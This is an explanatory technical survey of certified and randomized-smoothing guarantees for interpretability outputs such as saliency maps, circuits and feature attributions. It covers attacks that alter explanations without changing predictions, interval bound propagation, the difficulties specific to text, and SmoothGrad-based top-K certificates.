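# Certified and smoothed guarantees for interpretability outputs

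## What a guarantee on an interpretation is, and two basic ways to compute one

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained machine learning model computes and why it gives the answers it does. Its methods take a model, usually together with an input, and return an interpretation output, which is something a person can read. Most outputs are one of four kinds.

An attribution scores how much each input feature (a pixel, a patch of an image, or a token, which is the word or word-piece a language model reads) matters to a prediction. Attributions for images are usually called saliency maps. For example, a heat map might highlight one lung in a chest X-ray that a model labels "pneumonia". A concept score measures how strongly a human-named concept is present in an input or in the model's internal state, such as 0.8 for "striped" on a photograph of a zebra. Learned features come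 without names. To find them, researchers train a small extra network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a language model's internal numbers (its activations) as a long list of entries that are nearly all zero. They then look at which texts activate each entry; one might respond to recipes. A circuit is a subset of a network's components or connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as the few dozen units an image classifier might use to recognise stop signs. Automated circuit discovery mostly relies on heuristics, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that these have no provable guarantee over a continuous range of inputs.

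People act on interpretability outputs. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagine a doctor who chooses a biopsy site from the highlighted part of a pathology image. If a visually identical image would have highlighted a different spot, the choice of site is unreliable, even when the diagnosis is right for both images. A guarantee on an interpretation is a proof that, within stated limits, the interpretation cannot change in this way.

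### Same prediction, different explanation

Researchers already knew that tiny, well-chosen changes to an image can flip a classifier's label. Ghorbani and his co-authors showed that such changes can also alter the attribution map while the label stays the same. Their attack changes each pixel value by at most ε and tries to alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. It takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the old map and the new one. They tested it on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with three attribution methods: the plain gradient of the class score, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a reference image) and DeepLIFT (which passes scores backwards through the layers). In every case the label stayed the same and the model's confidence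 barely changed, but the maps highlighted regions no person would pick. In one example, the model still recognises a trailer truck after the attack, but its map highlights a cloud above the truck.

Even random noise at ε = 8 left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. This figure overstates the damage, since neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without any visible effect, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact, so it is easier to dismiss than the truck and cloud examples.

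In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose a target attribution map in advance. They adjusted an image to bring its attribution close to the target while keeping the network's outputs nearly the same, measuring both differences by squared distance. They gave a picture of a dog the attribution of a cat, and gave another picture a map with legible text stating that the explanation had been manipulated. Across six attribution methods, with 100 images for each, no classifications changed, and the median change in the network's output was around one thousandth.

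The cause is the shape of the function. Many networks use the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, so the function is a patchwork of flat pieces joined at creases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the prediction is piecewise linear and changes continuously across a crease, but the gradient is piecewise constant and jumps. Dombrowski's group replaced the ReLU with a rounded version that has a sharpness parameter β. They proved that the (normalised) gradient map can then change by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface of equal output, where C depends on the weights. A smaller β makes the creases rounder and lowers this bound.

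Making a network's prediction robust is probably not enough to make its interpretation robust. On 1,000 small images, Ghorbani's group compared the direction that most changes the map with the direction that most changes the prediction score, and found the two close to perpendicular. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, observed that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, did not make its interpretations robust. Such training does yield sparser, more readable maps, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives mathematically why.

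Newer models have the same weakness. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, redirected the heat maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On ImageNet, the overlap between the most highlighted regions before and after fell to between 0.45 and 0.55 (1 means no change), while no class probability moved by more than 0.004. The effect was weaker on one of their other two datasets, where the overlap stayed above 0.7. For language models, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that changing a single token can alter which learned features appear active while the model's own activations hardly change. Stability also depends on the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*,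 compared three accurate chest X-ray classifiers and found that their ranking from most to least stable reversed when the method changed.

### Certificates, and the words that go with them

Ghorbani's paper includes the caveat that the attacks do not show that the gradient method is broken. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, and the map for the perturbed input correctly shows the sensitivity at that new input. Both maps can be faithful, meaning that they match what the model actually computes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can persuade people and still miss the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and need not agree. Stability is easier to define,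 but it can be achieved trivially by a useless method that returns the same blank map for every image.

A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence, that an output changes by no more than a stated amount under every change in a stated set. A test tries only some of those changes, so it can miss a failure. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an image of a handwritten eight. A strong attack, with 200 steps from each of ten random starts, failed to change the label, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same permitted size that the network classified as a two.

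The certified radius is the largest change that the certificate covers, measured in a stated unit. For images the unit is often ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to go from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to shift by about 8 each on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The certificate does not cover changes outside the radius or kinds of change outside the stated set. For this reason, *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that readers could mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of the model.

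Abstention means declining to label a pixel, token or component because no guarantee is available for it. Resolution is how fine an output's distinctions are, such as whether it distinguishes single pixels or only whole patches, gives a full ranking or only two labels, and separates close inputs or only distant ones. Lower resolution usually makes a certificate easier to obtain. For example, a map that only marks whether each pixel is in the top tenth does not change when two pixels inside that tenth swap ranks.

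### Randomized smoothing

Both basic techniques were developed for classifiers, which output a single label. Randomized smoothing replaces a function with its average or majority vote over random changes to its input, which limits how fast the result can change. The standard certificate comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

Take any classifier f and an image x. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run f on the noisy copy, and note the class. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f would choose most often over all possible draws of noise. Write p_A for the probability of that class and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

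R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where distance is ℓ2 and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.5, and f answers "dog" on 90% of noisy copies and "wolf" on the other 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change of length below 0.64, however cunning, can make g answer anything but "dog".

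The guarantee holds because moving x by a short distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the two-class case, among all classifiers that vote "dog" 90% of the time around x, the one that would lose the most "dog" votes after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of "dog" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The argument also requires no assumptions about f, which can be a network of any size and design. This later allowed researchers to average saliency maps in the same way.

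Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often that class wins. It then computes a lower confidence limit for p_A from this count. If the limit is above one half, the procedure takes one minus the limit as p_B and reports the radius; otherwise it abstains. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "dog", the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63.

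They set the permitted failure probability α to 0.001, which gives a confidence of 99.9%. This means that random sampling leads to a reported radius that does not hold in at most one run in a thousand. When the radius does hold, it covers all perturbations inside it, not just 99.9% of them.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if every copy gets the same label, n samples only establish a lower bound of α^(1/n) on p_A. With α = 0.001, that limits the radius to about 1.5σ for 100 samples, 2.5σ for 1,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Raising σ increases the limit, but the added noise obscures the image. On ImageNet, Cohen's group certified the correct label for 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0, but the radius of 3.0 required so much noise that ordinary accuracy dropped to 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.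 *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from propagating the noise analytically through a linear approximation of the model.

### Interval bound propagation

The other technique, interval bound propagation, is deterministic. It passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, so the final limits contain every reachable output. Gowal's group made it practical for training large networks.

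For a linear layer, it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and half-width r. If the layer computes Wz + b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The inputs have centres 0.5 and 0.2, and both half-widths are 0.1. The unit's centre is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Its half-width is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, because the two deviations add in the worst case, so the unit lies in [−0.1, 0.9]. A ReLU is a non-decreasing function, so applying it to the two ends gives the new interval, [0, 0.9]. Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for each class score, and if the lower limit for the predicted class exceeds the upper limits for all the others, the label is certified. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary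 runs of the network.

Interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on one another. If two units both hold a copy of x₁, their difference is always zero, but subtracting their intervals, both [0.4, 0.6], gives [−0.2, 0.2]. These errors accumulate with each layer. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) give an example of a tiny network where certification requires the difference between two class scores to stay below zero. The true maximum is −0.3, so the label is safe, but the interval method gives an upper bound of 0.6 and cannot certify it. They also prove that, for untrained networks without ReLUs, tightness (the ratio of the smallest possible output box to the one the intervals give) falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

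The usual remedy is to train the network so that its intervals stay narrow. This works surprisingly well, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent leading methods for certified training have interval propagation at their core. However, such training lowers ordinary accuracy and doesn't help certify an existing network. Tighter enclosures of the reachable values, such as the zonotopes and polyhedra listed in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), take more computation.

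### What each certificate is about

An interval certificate applies to the original network f and holds with certainty. When certification fails, one learns little, because the network may be stable and the bounds merely loose. A smoothing certificate holds with a stated confidence and applies to the smoothed function g, not to f. This hardly matters for a classifier, since one can deploy g instead. It matters more for an explanation, because the smoothed output is an average or a vote over noisy images that the model would not receive in ordinary use. The certificate does not establish whether that output still faithfully describes what the model does with the clean image. Intervals can certify the explanation of f itself if one also carries them through the gradient calculation.

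*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that smoothing has a small rate of false certificates, which it considers unacceptable where security is critical, and that it takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image. The number of runs seems the more serious problem, since α, the limit on the false certificate rate, can be made much stricter with little loss of radius. With 100,000 samples that all agree, tightening α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Smoothing also has the large advantage of needing no access to the weights. Despite the number of runs, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) judges that smoothing scales to larger models and datasets than exact verification does.

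A class label is easier to certify than a saliency map, because each image has only one label and a test set shows whether it is right. A saliency map for a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 scores. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, addressed the problem of certifying many outputs for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. A certificate that requires the whole output to stay fixed fails if a single pixel is unstable. Certifying each pixel separately at α = 0.001 makes the error probabilities add up, and over 50,176 pixels the combined bound exceeds one, so it guarantees nothing. Their method abstains on unstable pixels and corrects the statistics for the number of tests. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, applied this approach to attributions by labelling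 each pixel "important", "not important" or neither. It does not solve the lack of a ground truth. Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a photograph, so there is no counterpart to certified accuracy, and Levine and colleagues could only measure how far a map agrees with its own perturbed version. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) concludes that certification for explanations "barely exists". That is too harsh given the work above, but certification for explanations is still far behind certification for classifiers.

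## Stating the guarantee: what stays fixed, under which changes, and how often

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the label stays the same for every image within a given radius. For an explanation, researchers have to choose what stays the same, which changes to allow, how to measure sameness, and whether the guarantee covers every allowed change or only most of them. They choose differently but often describe the results with the same word, "stable" or "robust".

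### The object that stays fixed

The most obvious thing to hold fixed is the explanation itself. Levine and colleagues let the image change and require the saliency map to stay nearly the same. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, hold the prediction fixed instead. They treat an explanation as a selection of features, hide all the others, and ask whether the model's prediction stays the same when hidden features are revealed. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises a goldfish from the quarter of the image with the highest attribution scores. Revealing one more patch changes its answer to "axolotl". The explanation is unchanged, since the selected patches are the same, but those patches were not enough to determine the prediction.

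A map that is always blank is trivially stable, and Xue and colleagues point out a similar problem for predictions. If the explanation selects every feature, there are no features left to add, so the prediction cannot change. A certificate on the prediction is therefore of little use unless the explanation selects few features.

Work on circuits divides in a similar way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* takes a circuit as given and proves that its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's output for every input in a continuous region. *Certified Circuits* certifies that the list of components a discovery algorithm returns stays the same when someone edits the examples that define the concept. A circuit can have one property without the other. For example, the algorithm might return the same components for every edited dataset, even though those components stop matching the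 model when an image changes slightly.

### The allowed changes

Most certificates for images allow any change in pixel values up to an ℓ2 radius. Others allow each pixel or weight to vary within an interval, hidden features to be revealed, or a dataset to be edited. The unit of the radius determines which changes are covered. In *Certified Circuits*, a radius of five covers any five insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, so it covers replacing five images with slightly noisy copies but not adding the same slight noise to every image in the dataset.

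The training seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training, fits less easily into this scheme. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses two strongly correlated features, income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 retrainings with different seeds, income can rank as most important about half the time and the ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that with correlated features no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature above or below every other. If two equally good models weight the features in opposite orders, a complete ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. Averaging over many models and allowing ties avoids this conflict.

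A guarantee about seeds can't have a radius, because seed 7 is no closer to seed 8 than to seed 5,000. We can only state how often a ranking holds over randomly drawn seeds.

### Measuring sameness and counting the changes

The strictest measure requires the map to stay exactly the same. Levine and colleagues mention an earlier certificate that gives a radius within which this holds for the gradient map. Their own measure is top-K overlap, the number of pixels that are among the K highest-scoring both before and after the change. Anani and colleagues object that a single number per image does not show which pixels are reliable, and that a few unstable pixels can lower it. They certify a label for each pixel instead. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, compute an interval for each score in the map, which shows how far that score could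 move.

These measures can disagree about the same change. If three words' scores go from 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29 to 0.40, 0.29 and 0.31, no score moves by more than 0.02, but the third word replaces the second in the top two, so the top-2 overlap is half. If the scores go from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, the top-2 overlap is perfect, although the first word's lead falls from 0.30 to 0.01. Intervals are more informative when they are narrow. If the lower limits of the top K scores all exceed the upper limits of the rest, the top-K set can't change, whereas a fixed top-K set puts no limit on the scores.

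Guarantees also differ in how many of the allowed changes they cover. Interval and smoothing certificates cover all of them, though smoothing certificates do so with a stated confidence. Other guarantees cover only a share. For cases where the change consists of revealing more features, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, distinguish hard stability, where every addition of up to r features preserves the prediction, from soft stability, where a measured share of those additions does.

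A share is meaningful only for a given distribution of changes. Jin and colleagues draw uniformly from all possible additions, most of which are as large as the limit allows. With 100 hidden features and a limit of three, 97% of additions add exactly three features. A share of 99% is reassuring about accidental changes, but much less so against an attacker, who will look for the remaining 1%.

### One sentence, two certificates

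Take the film review "The plot was dull but I loved it". A classifier labels it positive, and an attribution method gives "loved" the highest score. Here are two guarantees that someone could report as "the explanation is stable":

- If anyone replaces one of the other words with a synonym from a fixed list, "loved" still has the highest score.
- If the classifier sees only "loved", and then up to two of the other seven words as well, it still answers "positive".

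The synonym guarantee and the guarantee about revealed words don't imply each other. A method that always highlights the seventh word would satisfy the synonym guarantee, whatever the classifier computes. The guarantee about revealed words doesn't involve recomputing the attribution, so it could hold even if changing "dull" to "boring" moved the highest score to "but".

Whether the guarantee holds also depends on the quantifier. There are 29 ways to reveal up to two of the seven words, counting the case of revealing none. Suppose the classifier outputs "negative" only on the input "was dull loved". Then a guarantee that covers all 29 is false, but one that covers at least 95% of them is true, as is one that covers every addition of a single word.

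The main families of methods make the following choices.

| Family | Work | What stays fixed | Allowed changes | Measure of sameness | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing, whole map | Levine and colleagues | Smoothed saliency map | Pixel changes up to an ℓ2 radius | Top-K overlap | Every one, with stated confidence |
| Gaussian smoothing, pixel by pixel | Anani and colleagues | Smoothed top-K map | Pixel changes up to an ℓ2 radius | Label per pixel, or abstention | Every one, with stated confidence |
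| Smoothing by random masks | Xue and colleagues | Prediction of a smoothed classifier from the selected features | Up to r features added | Same class | Every one |
| Sampling of additions | Jin and colleagues | Prediction of any classifier from the selected features | Up to r features added | Same class | A measured share, with stated error and confidence |
| Interval bounds | Wicker and colleagues | Gradient of the original network | Each input value or weight within an interval | Interval per score | Every one |
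| Voting over data subsets | *Certified Circuits* | Components of the voted circuit | Up to r edits to the example set | Label per component, or abstention | Every one, with stated confidence |
| Averaging over retrained models | Caraker and colleagues | Ranking of features | Training seed | Order of each pair, with ties | Most random draws |
| Solver proofs | *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | Agreement between a given circuit and the full model | Inputs, or the values that replace the rest of the network, within a region | Output difference of at most δ | Every one |

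### Why text is harder to specify

For images, the allowed changes are easy to specify, because an image is a grid of numbers and any nearby grid is also an image. Text is harder because it consists of discrete tokens, with nothing halfway between "dull" and "boring". Language models convert text into vectors (embeddings), which can change by small amounts, so researchers can define a region around a vector and apply the techniques developed for images. But most points in that region don't correspond to any text.

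A certificate for a region around a sentence's embedding may not cover rewordings of that sentence, a problem that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the "embedding gap" in *NLP Verification*. They embedded 3,400 ways a user might ask whether they are talking to a machine, and drew a tiny box around each point. A verifier proved that a small classifier gave the right label throughout 89% of the boxes. They then generated 144,500 variants of the questions, with changes such as typos and reordered words, and only 2% fell inside any box. Boxes ten times as wide caught 38% of the variants, but the same verifier couldn't certify any of the wider boxes. These certificates were for predictions, but a certificate for an attribution over the same region would have the same gap.

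Boxes drawn around each question and its own word-level variants did better. They contained 48% of the test variants, and a stronger verifier certified 12% of these boxes, compared with 2% of the wide boxes. Part of this gain arises because the test variants included the same types of word change used to draw the boxes.

Even a region full of real sentences may contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. When a language model rephrased a question about whether the speaker was human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If this sentence falls inside a certified box, the certificate guarantees the wrong label for it.

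The alternative is to define the changes in the text itself, for example as up to two word substitutions. The set of changes is then finite, which is an advantage over images, but it can be large. A 20-word sentence with ten candidates per word has 19,200 versions in which one or two words differ. The definition also needs a rule for which substitutions count as small. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, found spelling a poor guide because words with similar letters can have very different meanings. They instead measured the similarity of sentence embeddings from a separate network, how much less predictable the new text was under the language model GPT-2, and the increase in grammatical errors.

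In one example, "press the delete key" becomes "hit the delete key". The embedding similarity is 0.98 and the classifier's label stays the same, but the old and new attribution maps are almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Measuring changes by embedding distance would let a certificate cover such rewordings, but the certificate would also inherit the errors of the network that computes the distance.

A tiny edit can also reverse a text's meaning. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" changes a single word, and the explanation ought to change with it, so an explanation that stayed the same under every one-word edit would be defective. Which edits are harmless also depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues include negation among their variants, which is reasonable for their questions because "Are you a robot?" and "Aren't you a robot?" mean the same thing. Negation would be unsuitable for film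 reviews, where it can reverse the verdict.

This is less of a problem for guarantees on the prediction, where the only change is to reveal hidden words. If revealing "not" flips the answer, the test correctly detects that the explanation left out a word that matters.

Insertions and deletions also make it harder to match scores between the original and perturbed inputs. Pixel 500 of a perturbed image corresponds to pixel 500 of the original, but an inserted word shifts everything after it and has no score in the original map. Masking a word avoids this problem, and so does replacing it with a word that has the same number of tokens.

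### What counts as a feature in generated text

All this assumes that the text is given and the prediction is a label. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates the resulting ambiguity with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score for its effect on "noir", most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", because these words help predict the next one. If only the prompt can receive a score, the top word is "black". One could also ask which prompt words explain the whole French sentence. The model, the text and the attribution method are the same in all three cases.

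Nguyen proposes that every attribution for generated text should state five things:

- the model score it divides up, such as the probability of a token or its logarithm;
- what the calculation holds fixed;
- the output it explains, such as one token or a whole passage;
- the process by which the model generates text;
- the features that are eligible to receive a score.

Without them, a reader can easily misread a map. Suppose a summary contains an invented name, and the attribution for that name falls mostly on the words the model wrote just before it. The map only shows what helped predict the next token, so the reader would be wrong to conclude that the source document played no part. To find out what in the document led to the name, the reader would need to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document's words.

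Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%, with most of the rest on formatting tokens. Holding the model's words fixed and scoring only the prompt changed nearly half of the prompt tokens in the top five. Explaining a token's probability instead of its log probability changed more than half. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the shares may well differ for longer texts.

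The input and the model stayed the same in these comparisons. A certificate that four of the top five tokens stay in the top five under any synonym swap would therefore apply to only one of the maps, and switching to another map could replace two or three of the five. The list of possible features is even longer for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several rounds. If a blank first becomes "city" and later "Paris", one can attribute the final word to the prompt, the intermediate draft or a particular round.

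Certifying such a map is also difficult because a changed prompt may lead the model to write a different answer. The two maps then explain different words, and there is no natural way to compare them. Holding the original answer fixed makes them comparable, but the certificate then describes how the changed prompt supports text that the model might never have written in response to it.

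## Certifying saliency maps by adding Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing carries over to saliency maps fairly easily, because a popular way of making these maps already averages over noise. SmoothGrad, a 2017 method designed to make the maps look cleaner, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradient maps. Levine and colleagues proved that a modified version also yields a certificate, which states at least how many of the K highest scores will stay in the top K under any change to the image within an ℓ2 radius ρ.

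### How far one averaged score can move

The certificate for classifiers is about vote shares, but it extends to saliency scores between 0 and 1 because each score can be treated as the probability of a vote. If a pixel scores 0.7 on a noisy copy, we can replace that score with a coin flip that lands heads 70% of the time. Over many noisy copies, the share of heads approaches the pixel's average score. Each flip has only two outcomes, so Cohen and colleagues' argument about overlapping clouds of noisy copies applies to it.

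Write z for a pixel's average score over all draws of noise with standard deviation σ. Levine and colleagues show that Φ⁻¹(z) changes by at most ρ/σ when the image moves by at most ρ. To guarantee that one pixel stays ranked above another, we have to allow for the first falling by ρ/σ on this scale while the second rises by ρ/σ. This gives the floor function

L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ).

If a pixel has average score z, no pixel that now averages L(z) or less can overtake it on any image within distance ρ. For example, if σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, then 2ρ/σ = 0.3. For a pixel that averages 0.8, L(0.8) = Φ(0.84 − 0.3) = 0.71, so no pixel that now averages 0.71 or less can overtake it. Solving the condition for ρ gives the radius formula for classifiers again, with the two pixels' average scores in place of p_A and p_B.

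### From pairs of scores to top-K overlap

The overlap certificate needs only one comparison of this kind. With the averaged scores sorted from highest to lowest, if the floor of the i-th score is at least as high as the (2K − i)-th score for some i up to K, then at least i of the current top K remain in the top K. The certificate uses the largest such i.

A small example shows why the condition uses rank 2K − i. Let K = 10 and i = 7, so the comparison is between the 7th and 13th scores. Suppose the 7th score is 0.60, with a floor of 0.48, and the 13th is 0.45. The condition holds, and since L rises with z, all of the top seven stay at or above everything ranked 13th or lower. Now suppose a perturbation left only six of the original ten in the top ten. The four newcomers would come from rank 11 or lower, so at least one would come from rank 14 or lower. But the original top seven all still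 score at least as high as that newcomer, so they must be in the top ten too. The overlap is therefore at least seven, which contradicts the assumption of six.

So the certificate can hold even when adjacent scores, such as the 10th and 11th, are nearly equal, as they usually are in a map with many thousands of scores. But as i approaches K, the two ranks get closer together, so certifying an overlap close to 100% requires a sharp drop in the scores around rank K.

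### Why averaging gradients was not enough

In practice the averages come from a finite number q of noisy copies, so each has a sampling error. Levine and colleagues bound it with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the mean of q independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expectation. For all n scores in the map to be within c of their true averages with probability p, it is enough that

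c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q) ).

The empirical floor is then L̂(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c, which subtracts c twice because the higher score may be an overestimate and the lower one an underestimate.

They count the three colour values of each pixel separately, so a 224 × 224 image has n = 150,528 scores. With p = 0.95, the logarithm is 15.6. The usual recommendation for SmoothGrad is 50 noisy copies, which gives c = √(15.6/100) = 0.395. Two scores would then have to differ by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, even without allowing for a perturbation. With 8,192 copies, c drops to 0.031 and the required gap to about 0.06. The error shrinks only with the square root of q, so making it 13 times smaller takes 164 times as many gradient computations.

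Even with 8,192 copies, the plain averaged gradient gave bounds that guaranteed almost nothing. This is probably because each gradient map is divided by its largest value to put the scores between 0 and 1. In a typical map a few values are far larger than the rest, so nearly all the others end up close to zero. A score with an average below 0.062 can't be certified to beat even a score of exactly zero, because subtracting c twice leaves nothing above zero. A variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients pushes the small scores down further. Its best certificate guaranteed 0.00023 of the top K. With K set to a fifth of all scores, that is about 7 out of 30,000.

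Sparsified SmoothGrad solves this by discarding the sizes of the gradients. It sets the highest-scoring tenth (or some other chosen fraction) of each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0, so the average is the share of noisy copies on which a pixel reached the top tenth. A pixel that is always in the top tenth scores 1, however extreme the largest gradients are, so the averages can spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. On 64 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, the resulting bounds were no longer empty.

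A second variant, which sets everything outside the top tenth to zero but keeps graded values within it, helps to identify the cause. Its bounds were again nearly empty, but when Levine and colleagues also clipped the top 1% of values to 1, the bounds became almost as good as with two labels. So two labels aren't necessary as long as the few largest gradients don't set the scale.

The two-label version also has a certificate for individual pixels. If a pixel is in the top tenth on at least half of the noisy copies, its average is at least 0.5. The averages of all pixels add up to n/10, which limits how many can score high enough to overtake it. With σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 copies, an average of 0.5 has an empirical floor of 0.32, so the pixel is certified to stay in the top 0.1/0.32, or 31%, of the map, which is fairly loose for a pixel that usually ranks in the top tenth.

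A map can withstand attacks even when its certificate guarantees little or nothing. Levine and colleagues also attacked the maps of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The clipped variant withstood the attacks better than ordinary SmoothGrad. The squared variant did about as well as the clipped one, although its certificates on ImageNet were close to zero. They also trained a digit classifier on attacks against its own gradient maps, a method that provides no certificate. Under attack, the top-K overlap was above 80%, compared with 57% for ordinary training.

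### How small the covered changes are

The ImageNet certificates use ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of this length, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values, alters each value by 0.03/√150,528 = 0.000077, or 0.02 of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This is the largest average change per value possible within the radius.

An ordinary image file can store only whole steps, not a fiftieth of one, so the radius allows one-step changes to at most 58 of the 150,528 colour values. An attack that shifts every colour value by 8 steps, the size at which Ghorbani and colleagues found even random noise disruptive, has an ℓ2 length of 12.2, about 400 times the certified radius.

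The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.2, smoothing typically shifts each colour value by about 51 steps. For the same scores, the floor depends only on ρ/σ, so more noise would allow a larger radius, but it would also obscure the image further, as with classifiers.

### Later bounds on whole maps

Many attacks limit the change in each colour value separately (an ℓ∞ limit) but don't limit its ℓ2 length. An ℓ∞ change of size L can have an ℓ2 length of up to √n × L, so converting an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ one shrinks the certified size by a factor of 388 for these images. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this loss by using differential privacy, a technique for adding noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was included.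 Here the noise should make it hard to tell from a noisy saliency map whether the image was the original or the perturbed one. The Rényi divergence measures how easily the distributions of noisy maps for the two images can be told apart. If it is small, the averaged map can't have changed much. Liu and colleagues used noise with fewer extreme values than Gaussian noise, and replaced the two labels with a score that declines smoothly with rank.

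On VOC2007 photographs, with the network VGG-16, they report guaranteed top-K overlaps of 0.672, 0.508 and 0.271 for ℓ∞ changes of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, or roughly 5, 8 and 10 brightness steps. These changes are far larger than the ones Levine and colleagues could certify, but the proof has a gap. The lemma behind these figures gives the divergence when a single number moves by L. An ℓ∞ attack can move all n numbers by L at once, and for independent noise the divergences add up, so the total can be n times as large. The guaranteed overlaps therefore don't follow. The same method also covers ℓ2 changes with Gaussian noise, where this problem does not arise.

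The graded scores do seem to work better when computing time is short. With 15 noisy copies, the overlap under attack was 61%, against 48% for Sparsified SmoothGrad, and with 30 copies it was 66% against 57%. With two labels and few copies, many pixels tie, and breaking ties at random makes the top K unstable.

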